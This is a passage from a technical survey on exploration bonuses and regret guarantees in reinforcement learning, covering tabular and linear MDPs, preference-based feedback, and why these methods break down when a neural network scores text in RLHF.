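Since γ_T is about √(d log T), the regret is about d√T, up to logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the number of directions in which the learner can be uncertain, and the other from the radius of the confidence set. For one-hot features, where d = A, this general bound becomes A√T, which is worse than the √(AT) that the count bonus achieves.

The bound now depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of responses. However, d√T is smaller than T only once T exceeds d². That takes 100 rounds with 10 features, but about 17 million with 4,096, a common size for the last layer of a language model.

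Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also use the determinant to save computation, by letting the learner keep its chosen action until the determinant has doubled. In their setting, where the available actions stay the same, this raises the regret bound by a factor of only about √2. With d = 10 and λ = 1, the learner would search for the best action at most 67 times in 1,000 rounds.

### Carrying the bonus backwards through time

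In a decision process with several steps, an action can be worth trying because of what it leads to, even if the learner knows the action itself well. For example, suppose a run has up to 20 steps with two actions at each, where one action continues the run and the other ends it. If the learner earns a reward only by completing all 20 steps, choosing at random will succeed about once in a million runs.

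An optimistic learner does much better if it knows that outcomes are deterministic, because one trial then shows what an action does. Suppose it has found the first five correct actions. The actions at step 6 are untried and keep the highest possible value. The learner passes this value back through the earlier steps, so it repeats the five correct actions and then tries a new one. Each failed run eliminates one of the 20 wrong actions, so the learner succeeds within 21 runs. This limit relies on a wrong action ending the run. If wrong actions led to unseen states instead, the learner would have to explore those too.

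Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm for tabular MDPs, UCB-VI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"). They assume a known reward between 0 and 1 at each step and unknown transition probabilities. The learner estimates these probabilities by counting: P̂(s′|s, a) is the fraction of visits to state s with action a that led to state s′. Before each run, it works backwards from the last step, h = H, to the first:

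Q̄_h(s, a) = min{ H, r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′|s, a) · V̄_(h+1)(s′) + b(s, a) }, V̄_h(s) = max over a of Q̄_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V̄_(H+1) is zero. Q̄_h(s, a) is an optimistic estimate of the total reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. In the run itself, the learner takes the action with the highest Q̄ at every step.

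The simpler of the two bonuses is 7HL/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the same count as before and L is a logarithmic factor. The bonus includes the factor H because a wrong guess about the next state can reduce later reward by up to H.

The proof that these values are optimistic also works backwards. Suppose V̄_(h+1) is at least the true optimal value V⋆_(h+1) in every state. The estimate at step h could then be too low only if the average of V⋆_(h+1) is lower under P̂ than under the true probabilities, and the bonus covers that error. The proof therefore needs a confidence interval for this one average rather than for the whole distribution over S possible next states. Azar and colleagues used this to reduce the dependence of regret on the number of states from S to √S.

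Foster and Rakhlin show that the shortfall of a run is then at most a sum of bonus-like terms along the path the learner takes. Because the learner visits those states, their counts rise, and the bonuses add up as they did for single actions. For large T, the regret of the simpler version is about √(H³SAT). The second bonus replaces the worst-case range H with the observed variance of the next state's value. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that this removes a factor of √H from the regret, which then matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

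In text generation, where only the reward is unknown, the same backward calculation works with a bonus for uncertainty about the reward. The optimistic value of an unfinished text is then the highest upper bound on the reward among its possible completions.

### Linear transitions

When there are too many states to count, the learner can combine the backward calculation with the elliptical bonus. Jin and colleagues do this for linear MDPs, in which

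r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ and P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′),

with a known φ and unknown θ and μ, which may differ from step to step. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB ("least-squares value iteration" with upper confidence bounds), again goes from the last step to the first. At step h, it takes every past visit and fits a linear function of φ(s, a) to the observed r + V̄_(h+1)(s′). It then adds γ_t · √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), using a separate matrix V for each step, and caps the result at H.

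There is an apparent problem with this. The optimistic value V̄_(h+1) is not linear in the features, because it contains a square root, a maximum and a cap. Why should a linear function fit it one step earlier? The reason is that the regression has to predict only the reward plus the average of V̄_(h+1) over next states, and for any function V,

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′) = φ(s, a)ᵀ( θ + Σ μ(s′) · V(s′) ).

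The state and action appear only in φ(s, a), and everything else is a fixed vector. So the learner can add a complicated bonus to the values at step h + 1 and still have a correct linear model at step h.

Here the radius γ_t must be proportional to dH, with d in place of √d, because the learner computed V̄_(h+1) from the same data it now uses for the regression. The confidence set must therefore be valid for every value function the algorithm might have produced, and each of those contains a d × d matrix. The regret is about H² · √(d³T), regardless of the number of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that a later algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, achieves d · √(H³T), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

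Weaker forms of linearity are not enough for this method. Foster and Rakhlin report that if only the optimal values are linear in φ, every algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in d or H in the worst case. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, study an intermediate condition, under which the calculation above gives a linear result whenever the next step's action values are linear. The usual bonus breaks this condition because a square root is not linear. They construct a bonus that preserves it, but the data and running time needed grow exponentially with the number of actions. This is feasible for two or three actions but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

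### What the method has used

For whole responses, the learner needs only the linear bonus for a single choice, which makes no assumption about transitions. Even this simpler version uses four things:

1. A known feature map. Foster and Rakhlin mention the second-to-last layer of a pretrained network as a possible φ, but the analysis requires φ to stay fixed while V accumulates data. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, point out that good features are hard to obtain and that practitioners usually choose a network architecture instead.
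2. Linearity. The average reward has to be a linear function of φ. Jin and colleagues allow an error of ζ in the linear model of an MDP, at the cost of extra regret proportional to ζT.
3. A closed-form width. The largest value of a linear function on an ellipsoid has a formula, so one d × d matrix gives the bonus of every response. For another class of reward functions, the learner would have to search, for each response, for the function that fits the data acceptably and scores that response highest.
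4. An action set that can be searched. The learner has to find the response with the highest upper bound. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, even with linear rewards, and LSVI-UCB simply goes through all actions in every state it has visited. For a language model that works token by token, the search would cover exponentially many sequences, as Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, observe.

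## What did the tabular and linear algorithms for preference feedback achieve?

A learner that receives comparisons instead of numerical rewards has to choose two responses per round rather than one. Theorists have extended both count bonuses and linear bonuses to this kind of feedback. The resulting algorithms have guarantees on the number of comparisons, but several choose the pair by solving an optimisation problem with no known fast solution method. These papers leave out the KL penalty, so regret here means only lost reward.

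### A duel in every state

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to dueling bandits, which have several options and no states. The learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins, until it can identify the best one.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step and compares the actions in each state separately. To choose the ninth token of a ten-token sentence, for example, it would try two tokens in that position, complete each sentence with the best tenth token it has already found, and ask the annotator which sentence is better.

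The learner has to reach a state before it can hold a duel there. Xu and colleagues give it an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and run an ordinary tabular algorithm on this reward. Learning to reach the state therefore takes many trial runs but no labels.

If the total reward is at most 1 and preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about H²SA/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons. The number of states, S, rules out this algorithm for text, because every unfinished text is a state with its own duel. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token texts.

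The reduction also needs an assumption about how often the better policy wins a comparison. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 in 10% of its runs and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first is ten times better on average, but an annotator who always prefers the higher reward will choose the second policy's trajectory 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues show that three policies can also beat one another in a cycle. They rule out both problems by assuming that the better policy's probability of winning exceeds ½ by at least a constant times the difference in value.

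Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether this requirement is met depends on the scale of the rewards. The better policy in the example wins 52% of comparisons, but would win only 34% if all rewards were 100 times larger. A learner that fits a reward to the comparisons avoids this problem because it can average the fitted reward over each policy's runs instead of counting wins.

### Two guesses about the reward

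*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does fit a reward. Posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over the unknown rewards and transitions, which narrows as data arrive. In each round, the algorithm draws two independent samples, computes the best policy for each, and receives a preference between the two resulting trajectories. While the distribution is wide, the samples and their policies tend to differ, so the algorithm explores without a bonus.

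A preference label compares two whole trajectories and does not show which steps led to the preference. Novoseller and colleagues represent each trajectory as a vector that counts its visits to each state–action pair. The difference in reward between two trajectories is linear in the difference between their count vectors, so linear regression can estimate how much each step contributed. Steps that occur equally often in both trajectories cancel out.

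Their proof assumes that the probability of winning is linear in the reward difference (½ plus a constant times the difference) rather than logistic. The regret is then about S√(2AT log A), where T counts individual steps. This figure is an average over problems drawn from the learner's initial distribution, and it holds only asymptotically, once the estimated transitions have converged. Xu and colleagues object that convergence could take time exponential in the horizon H. In their simulations, on a 4 × 4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, the duelling method found better policies than posterior sampling from the same number of runs. But the test measured only the final policy, and posterior sampling was designed to keep regret low during learning.

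Novoseller and colleagues also explain why the usual regret proof for linear bonuses did not carry over to preference feedback. The proof worked for numerical rewards because each new observation reduced the same width that bounded the learner's loss. With preferences, the learner loses reward on both trajectories but learns only from the difference between their features. If it compares two copies of the same poor response, it incurs the full regret and learns nothing.

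### Choosing the most informative pair

Pacchiano and colleagues restore that connection by choosing both policies together. They assume that the reward of a trajectory τ is φ(τ)ᵀθ⋆, with a known feature vector φ(τ) of dimension d and an unknown θ⋆. The features may depend on the trajectory as a whole, which suits responses that people judge only when they are complete. Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of the trajectories that policy π produces. When the transitions are known, each round has five steps:

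1. Fit the reward by logistic regression. If zᵢ is the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i, the estimate θ̂ maximises Σ log σ(zᵢᵀθ) − (λ/2)·‖θ‖². If θ̂ is longer than the known limit on θ⋆, the algorithm replaces it with a vector within the limit whose predicted win rates are as close as possible.
2. Build the confidence set. This is again an ellipsoid, (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ γ_t², but the matrix V = κλI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ now accumulates feature differences. The radius γ_t is roughly 2κ√(d log t), where κ is a constant that depends on the slope of the logistic function.
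3. Discard policies that are certainly worse than another. Write w(π, π′) for the width of a pair, the square root of (φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀV⁻¹(φ(π) − φ(π′)). Policy π survives if (φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀθ̂ + γ_t · w(π, π′) ≥ 0 for every rival π′.
4. Among the survivors, choose the two policies π₁ and π₂ with the largest width.
5. Draw one trajectory from each, ask for a label, and add the new difference to V.

Step 3 is where optimism comes in. The left-hand side is the largest advantage that π could have over π′ under any θ in the confidence set, so the algorithm discards π only if some rival is better under all of them. (In steps 3 and 4, the algorithm actually uses a version of V built from the policies' average features, and enlarges γ_t to cover the difference.)

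The regret bound takes one line. If the confidence set contains θ⋆, the best policy π⋆ always survives, and the shortfall of π₁ satisfies

(φ(π⋆) − φ(π₁))ᵀθ⋆ ≤ (φ(π⋆) − φ(π₁))ᵀθ̂ + γ_t · w(π⋆, π₁) ≤ 2γ_t · w(π⋆, π₁) ≤ 2γ_t · w(π₁, π₂).

The second inequality holds because π₁ survived the test against π⋆. The third holds because π⋆ and π₁ were both available in step 4, and the algorithm chose the widest pair. The same argument applies to π₂. The loss is therefore at most a multiple of the width of the pair that the annotator compares, and the elliptical potential lemma limits how long such widths can stay large. The algorithm compares two similar policies only when all the surviving policies are similar, and then they are all nearly as good as π⋆.

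The three responses from the earlier example show how the choice of pair changes. Their features are (1, 0) for an explanation, (0, 1) for examples and (0.71, 0.71) for a mixture. Let V start as the identity matrix, and suppose the algorithm has not discarded anything. The widest pair is the explanation against the examples, with a width of 1.41, while either of them against the mixture has a width of 0.77. After nine comparisons of the first pair, its width is 0.32 and the other two pairs have a width of 0.33, so the algorithm next compares the mixture with one of the other responses. The first nine labels show whether explanations are worth more than examples, but not whether having more of both is better.

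The algorithm discards policies slowly. Because κ is at least 4, the radius at δ = 5% is at least 14. The algorithm can discard a response in favour of one whose estimated reward is 0.5 higher only when the width of the pair falls below 0.036, which takes more than 750 comparisons.

### What the slope constant costs

The slope constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over the possible reward gaps x, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Since σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), this works out to

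κ = 2 + e^x + e^(−x), evaluated at the largest gap.

κ measures how hard it is to estimate a reward gap from wins and losses. If n annotators compare the same two responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √(κ/n), with κ evaluated at the true gap.

| Reward gap | κ | Labels for a standard error of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 88,000 |

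At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so even a thousand labels would probably all go to the better one.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the range of rewards can grow in proportion to the length of a trajectory. If each of 20 steps can earn up to ½, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to 10. Comparing single actions, each judged by its best possible continuation, would replace this range with the largest loss from one wrong action, but annotators would need to know what the best continuation is.

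A learner rarely needs to know a gap of 10 precisely, because a rough estimate is enough to reject the worse response. The worst-case bounds include κ anyway. For known transitions, the regret of Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm is at most about

κ · d · √T,

up to logarithms and the limits on the lengths of φ and θ⋆. Doubling the number of features doubles the bound, and raising the largest gap from 5 to 10 multiplies it by almost 150. The calculation of the standard error suggests that √κ should be enough. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do obtain √κ, from a tighter confidence set.

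Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound of κd√T becomes informative only after 90,000 comparisons when the largest gap is 5 and there are 10 features. With 4,096 features and the same gap, it takes 15 billion comparisons. If the largest gap is 10, it takes about 490 million comparisons even with 10 features.

### When the transitions are unknown

If the transitions are unknown, the learner can't compute φ(π) exactly. Pacchiano and colleagues estimate the transitions by counting and add a second bonus for the error. For an action that the learner has tried N times in a state, this bonus is

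min{ 2η, 4η · √(U/N) },

where η is a multiple of the largest possible total reward and U is approximately H · log(SA). The algorithm adds up these bonuses along the trajectories that a policy would produce under the estimated transitions. Call the average total B(π). The survival test in step 3 gains the terms B(π) and B(π′), which makes it harder to discard a policy whose consequences are unclear. In step 4, the algorithm now maximises

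γ_t · w(π₁, π₂) + 2B(π₁) + 2B(π₂).

The algorithm may therefore choose two policies with similar features because they lead to states it has seldom visited. The regret becomes

κd√T + H² · √(SAdT) + H^(3/2) · S · √(AdT),

again up to logarithms. The two new terms contain the numbers of states and actions but not κ, because the learner observes transitions directly and has to infer only the reward from comparisons. Text generation has known transitions, so only the first term applies to it.

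### Later algorithms

Zhan and colleagues noticed that the algorithm could choose its pairs before seeing any labels, because the matrix V depends on which pairs the annotator compares but not on the answers. Their algorithm, REGIME, first learns the transitions without human help. It then repeatedly picks the widest pair of policies and updates V as though the comparison had already happened. It runs the policies and sends the trajectories to annotators only after planning all the comparisons, so the annotators can work in parallel.

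To find a policy within ε of the best, REGIME needs about κ²d²/ε² labels, regardless of the number of states. Zhan and colleagues calculate that the earlier algorithm would need about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε², because it uses a label on every run, including those that mainly provide information about transitions. Because REGIME plans ahead, it can't discard bad policies along the way and may use labels to distinguish between two of them. It also doesn't control regret while collecting data.

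*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear contextual bandit in which each action is a complete response. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, its method uses an exploration bonus to select comparisons, and the shortfall of the final policy is about d√(κ/T). If the list of candidate responses is short, the learner can calculate the width of every pair, since sixteen candidates, for example, make only 120 pairs.

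*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) attaches the bonus to individual steps. An action gets a bonus equal to the largest possible total reward if its squared width φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is above a threshold, and no bonus otherwise. Here Σ accumulates the features of past state–action pairs. The algorithm repeatedly compares trajectories from its past policies with those of a fixed baseline policy, fits the reward, and improves the policy by policy gradient on the reward plus the bonus.

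The fitted reward stays fixed during all the policy updates in a cycle, so with 100 updates per cycle, the algorithm needs roughly one comparison for every 100 samples. Du and colleagues suggest this is why RLHF works with so little human feedback. In their guarantee, however, the part of the error due to the reward estimate falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per cycle, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons.

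They also analyse neural networks, though in a form that stays close to the linear case. The networks have two layers with ReLU activations, which means that each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. Training changes only the first layer. The proof treats the set of active neurons for each input as fixed at its random initial state, which makes the output linear in the weights, with md features for a network of width m. It relies on four assumptions:

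- An infinitely wide network of this kind can represent the true reward with weights close to their initial values.
- Inputs rarely fall near the boundary where a neuron switches on.
- Comparisons with the baseline policy vary enough to identify the reward.
- The fitted value function stays accurate, up to a fixed error, on the states that the best policy visits.

Even then, the bound includes an approximation error proportional to m^(−1/16). Halving that error would take a network 65,536 times as wide, and the number of cycles would have to grow with the width.

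Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) replaces the exploration bonus with random noise. The algorithm applies to linear MDPs, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give its regret as d³√(κT).

| Algorithm | Setting | Source of exploration | Guarantee, up to logarithms | Is the choice computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear reward, tabular transitions | Widest pair of surviving policies, plus counts | Regret κd√T if transitions are known | Not in general |
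| Zhan and colleagues | Linear reward; tabular, low-rank or linear transitions | Widest pair of policies, chosen before labeling | Error ε after κ²d²/ε² labels | Not in general |
| Das and colleagues | Linear contextual bandit | Bonus for uncertain pairs | Final shortfall d√(κ/T) | Yes, for a short list of responses |
| Du and colleagues | Linear reward; also two-layer networks | Fixed bonus for each uncertain step | Error ε plus approximation errors, with polynomially many samples in the linear case | Yes, by policy gradient |
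| Wu and Sun | Linear MDP | Random noise | Regret d³√(κT) | Yes |

The label count from Zhan and colleagues and the sample count from Du and colleagues also leave out factors that depend on the horizon and the sizes of the features and parameters.

### Why the widest pair is hard to find

When the reward is known, the best policy in a tabular problem is easy to compute, because the total reward is a sum over steps and the learner can work backwards from the last one. The bonus that Du and colleagues use is also a sum over steps. The width of a pair of policies is instead the norm of a sum, so whether a step increases or decreases it depends on what the other steps contribute.

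Finding the widest pair can be as hard as the maximum-cut problem, which is the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Suppose a decision process visits the nodes one at a time and puts each in group A or group B. Each link has its own feature, and its two ends are labeled "start" and "finish". Choosing A for a node adds 1 to the features of links that start there and subtracts 1 from those that finish there, and choosing B does the reverse. At the end, a link's feature is 2 or −2 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise.

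Before any labels arrive, V is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the width depends only on the length of the feature difference. The widest pair consists of the best division and the same division with A and B swapped. Any algorithm that finds this pair solves the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. With 100 nodes, there are 2^100 sequences of choices. The problem is this hard even though the process has only one state per step, two actions and fully known transitions.

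More generally, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the width being a convex function of how often a policy visits each state–action pair. Maximising a convex function, unlike minimising one, is NP-hard in general, because the function can have a separate local maximum at each corner of the allowed region. They credit Efroni, Merlis and Mannor's *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021) with showing that such bonuses are intractable even in tabular problems with known transitions.

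The problem remains even if the learner is optimistic about only one policy. The learner could fix π′ as the previous policy and choose only the π that maximises φ(π)ᵀθ̂ + γ_t · w(π, π′). The first term is a sum over steps, but the second is still a norm, which does not split into such a sum.

### Random rewards in place of a bonus

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid maximising the norm by drawing a reward function at random. In round t, their algorithm does the following:

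1. Fit θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a limit on its length.
2. Draw θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance γ_t²V⁻¹.
3. Use any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy π_t for the reward φᵀθ̃.
4. Compare a trajectory from π_t with one from the previous policy, and add the feature difference to V.

The noise in θ̃ is largest in the directions that the data constrain least, so π_t tends to try features whose value is uncertain. Step 3 is an ordinary planning problem because the sampled reward is again a sum over steps. In the maximum-cut example, θ̃ assigns a weight to each link, and the learner chooses a group for each node by adding up the signed weights of its links. This takes 100 separate choices instead of a search over 2^100 sequences. The resulting policy may not belong to the widest pair.

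The random draw only has to be optimistic often enough. For a given comparison policy, let θ° be the point in the confidence ellipsoid where the best policy's improvement over it is largest. This improvement is a convex function of θ, so it is at least as large everywhere beyond the plane tangent to the ellipsoid at θ°. The random draw lands beyond that plane whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. (The proof uses a simpler lower bound of 8.6%.) In those rounds, the learner is at least as optimistic as one that had solved the hard problem, and the regret in the other rounds is larger by at most a constant factor.

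The price is a larger regret bound. In d dimensions, a typical draw lies about √d times as far from θ̂ as the edge of the ellipsoid, so the learner also tries many reward functions that the data have ruled out. The regret is at most about

√(κ · d³ · T),

up to logarithms. Compared with κd√T, this has an extra factor of √d but saves a factor of √κ, so it is smaller whenever d is below κ. With 10 features and a largest gap of 5, the bound becomes informative after about 6,000 rounds instead of 90,000. With 4,096 features, it takes around 410 billion rounds instead of 15 billion.

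A new training run and a new label in every round would be impractical, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also give a version that collects labels in batches. It gathers trajectory pairs until labelling them all would increase the determinant of V by a fixed factor. It then picks pairs to label one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the determinant most, until the determinant has grown by the same factor. This usually takes fewer labels and increases the regret bound only by a constant factor. The learner still has to find a new policy in every round.

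They tested the algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm and preferences computed from the task's built-in reward. Over 30 rounds and ten repetitions, all versions did about as well as PPO trained on the true reward, and the version that selected its comparisons needed the fewest labels. The experiment shows that the method runs, but it doesn't test the theory's radius, because they set γ_t to 0.01 + max(1, log t), which contains no κ and never exceeds 3.5 in 30 rounds.

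The theorem holds for any transitions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm can find nearly optimal policies. Like the elliptical bonus, it requires the reward to be linear in fixed, known features, because linearity allows a single random vector to represent a complete reward function.

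## What breaks when a neural network scores text?

Xie and colleagues dismiss the tabular and linear algorithms for preference feedback in one sentence of their related work discussion, without proof. They write that the bonuses in seven earlier papers are "tailored to linear models" and unsuitable when the learner uses an arbitrary class of functions, as with a language model.

Taken literally, the claim is a bit too sweeping. Two of the seven papers, by Novoseller and colleagues and by Wu and Sun, explore through random draws instead of a bonus. Du and colleagues cover a restricted kind of neural network. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, by Das and colleagues, includes a version of its algorithm for a general class of functions. The claim could still be right about the algorithms people can run in practice, depending on which assumption fails and how badly.

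Some of the obstacles are statistical, meaning the labels don't contain enough information, however much computing power the learner has. Others are computational, meaning the labels contain enough information but no known algorithm can use it in a reasonable time.

### Almost no response occurs twice

A count bonus works only if responses recur. Short answers such as "Canberra." recur often, but longer ones rarely do, even though a language model concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of the 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. If the model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 90%, it produces that exact response about once in 38,000 draws, and at 50% per token, about once in 10^30.

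KL-UCB's count bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of responses. With 10^470 responses, 100,000 rounds and δ = 5%, the optimistic reward of a response with an average score of ½ stays at the cap of 1 until the learner has tried it about 8,800 times. Almost every response therefore has the same optimistic reward. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a constant reward is π_ref, so the learner would keep sampling from the reference model and barely improve. Without the penalty it would do worse, because nearly all of the 10^470 tied responses are gibberish.

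Counting tokens instead of responses doesn't help, because each unfinished text is a separate state.

This obstacle is purely statistical. Storing the counts is easy, but a label for "It's Canberra." has no effect on the count for "The capital is Canberra.", and the √(AT) lower bound applies to every algorithm that assumes no connection between responses. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also describes counts as unsuited to large decision spaces. Counts may still work for something coarser than the text, such as the final answer to a maths problem, but then somebody has to decide which responses to treat as the same, and that decision is already a simple feature map.

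### A feature map that is right where the data are

With features, one label helps estimate the reward of many responses, but the elliptical bonus is valid only if the reward is linear in those features. Suppose each response has a single feature x, and the learner has seen 100 rewards at x = 1, with λ = 1. Then V = 101, and the width at x = 2 is 2/√101, or about 0.2. The width is small even though the learner has never seen a response with x = 2, because under the linear assumption the reward there is twice the reward at x = 1.

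Now let the reward change slope at x = 1.5, as a network with one ReLU neuron allows:

r(x) = θ₁ · x + θ₂ · max(0, x − 1.5).

The second term is zero at x = 1, so the 100 rewards contain no information about θ₂, and the reward at x = 2 could be almost anything.

If the learner knows where the kink is, it can treat x and max(0, x − 1.5) as two features and go back to the linear method. V becomes diag(101, 1), and the width at x = 2 is √(4/101 + 0.25), or 0.54. Nearly all of that width comes from λ, which in effect assumes that θ₂ is not too large. But training a network also moves the kink. If the kink can lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the width at x = 2 can be as large as 1.02, five times what the linear formula gives.

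A width that is too small can stop the learner from exploring. Suppose the slope is 0.3 up to the kink and 1.1 after it, so a response with x = 2 earns 1.0. Another response, with a separate feature, is known to earn 0.9. With γ_t = 1, the linear learner's upper bound at x = 2 is about 0.8, so it keeps choosing the response that earns 0.9 and loses 0.1 per round. With the kink as a second feature, the upper bound is 1.13 and the learner tries x = 2 straight away. The linear learner's problem is statistical, and more computing power wouldn't fix it because the learner already calculates its width exactly.

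In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a detailed recipe for online training, the reward model's output layer is linear. At any moment, the reward is therefore exactly linear in that layer's inputs, but training changes those inputs as well as the layer's weights.

The matrix V adds up features from past rounds, so it goes out of date when the network changes. The earlier learner had V = diag(10, 1) after trying nine explanation-only responses. If retraining swapped the network's two features, the old V would give the explanation-only response a width of 1 and the untried examples-only response a width of 0.32, the reverse of what they should be.

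The learner could recompute V after each update by running all the stored responses through the new network, which is feasible for 100,000 responses. V would then match the current features, but the proof still wouldn't apply, because it requires features that don't depend on the labels. Training fits the network's features to those labels, and other features might have fitted them equally well while implying different rewards for new responses. The ellipsoid leaves out this uncertainty about the features because it covers only the last layer.

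How much this matters depends on how much the features change during fine-tuning. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses policies with fixed features, which include language models with every layer frozen except the last. It cites some evidence that fine-tuning changes a large model so little that a linear approximation describes it well. If so, the linear theory might be a decent guide, but that is an empirical question. In that case, the right features may be the gradients with respect to all the weights rather than the last layer's inputs.

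### The width has no formula

Suppose the learner accepts that the reward is not linear and works directly with a confidence set of neural networks. The idea of a width survives. For two responses y and y′, it is the largest disagreement about their reward gap between two functions that both fit the past data:

w(y, y′) = max over f, g in the confidence set of { [f(y) − f(y′)] − [g(y) − g(y′)] }.

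Das and colleagues also define their general bonus through a confidence set. Their algorithm keeps a set of near-optimal responses for each prompt and compares the two with the highest uncertainty. So extending the bonus beyond linear models poses no conceptual difficulty.

For linear rewards, the maximum has a closed form because the confidence set is an ellipsoid. The Bradley–Terry model applies a fixed curve to the linear reward gap to get a win probability, which makes it a generalised linear model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) shows that the win probabilities under two linear reward functions differ by no more than the reward gaps do, so the same matrix of feature differences bounds the uncertainty.

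With a neural network, the learner would have to search for f and g by training two networks to disagree as much as possible about y and y′ while keeping both close to the best fit on all past comparisons. Neither the disagreement nor the constraint is convex in the weights, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. If it misses the most extreme pair of networks, the computed width is too small and the learner loses the guarantee of optimism.

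Every pair of responses also needs its own search. For a single prompt with sixteen candidate responses, comparing all pairs takes 120 searches. Each search is a small matrix calculation with a linear model, but a full training run with a neural network.

*RLHF Workflow* ran into this problem directly. Its theoretical algorithm has a main policy that maximises the fitted reward and a second policy that seeks uncertainty. Since the uncertainty has no analytical form outside the linear case, the experiments used a substitute: sample eight responses at two different temperatures, rank them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. (The temperature controls how random the sampling is.)

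That substitute selects the largest estimated gap rather than the most uncertain one. If the reward model is right about a large gap, the better response almost always wins and a label adds very little information. Comparing two responses with equal estimated rewards could be far more informative. The reward model that ranked the responses also supplied the preferences, so the new data couldn't correct its mistakes. The final model beat ordinary offline DPO on chat benchmarks (for example, 31.3% to 22.5% on a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval), but the two methods differed in both the source of the data and how pairs were chosen.

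Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They say confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks, "let alone LLMs", and they designed a training loss that doesn't need them. However, their regret theorem assumes a linear reward with fixed features.

The lack of a formula for the width is a computational obstacle. There may also be a statistical one. Even a learner that could calculate the width might need too many labels, depending on the eluder dimension of the network class.

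### How large the matrix becomes

With 4,096 features, V has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, a small fraction of the memory the language model uses. Tuyls and colleagues reduce the features to 512 with a random projection, which leaves about 260,000 entries. They update the inverse of V directly after each response. This takes on the order of d² operations, far fewer than producing one token with a model of several billion parameters.

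The calculation looks very different if every parameter counts as a feature. That is what the linear approximation to a whole network implies. For weights θ close to their starting values θ₀,

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ₀(x, y) + ∇r_θ₀(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

so the feature vector is the gradient ∇r_θ₀(x, y), with one entry per weight. For 8 billion weights, V would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries and take up about 260 million terabytes. At 10^15 operations per second, one operation per entry would take 18 hours, and the learner would have to do this for every label.

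Fortunately, the learner never needs the full matrix. After n labels, V differs from λI in at most n directions, and a standard identity gives the squared width from inner products alone:

φᵀV⁻¹φ = ( φᵀφ − kᵀ(λI + K)⁻¹k ) / λ.

K is the n × n matrix of inner products between the past feature vectors, and k lists their inner products with φ. In the example with 100 rewards at x = 1, this gives 4 − 400/101 = 4/101, the same squared width as before. For 100,000 labels, K has 10^10 entries and takes up 40 gigabytes. Calculating that many gradients and inner products takes a lot of compute, but random projections can shorten the vectors with some loss of accuracy.

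Having so many features also creates a statistical problem, which this identity doesn't solve. The linear regret bound becomes informative only after about d² labels, which is 17 million for the last layer and 6.4 × 10^19 for all the weights. With 100,000 labels and 8 billion features, nearly all directions have no data.

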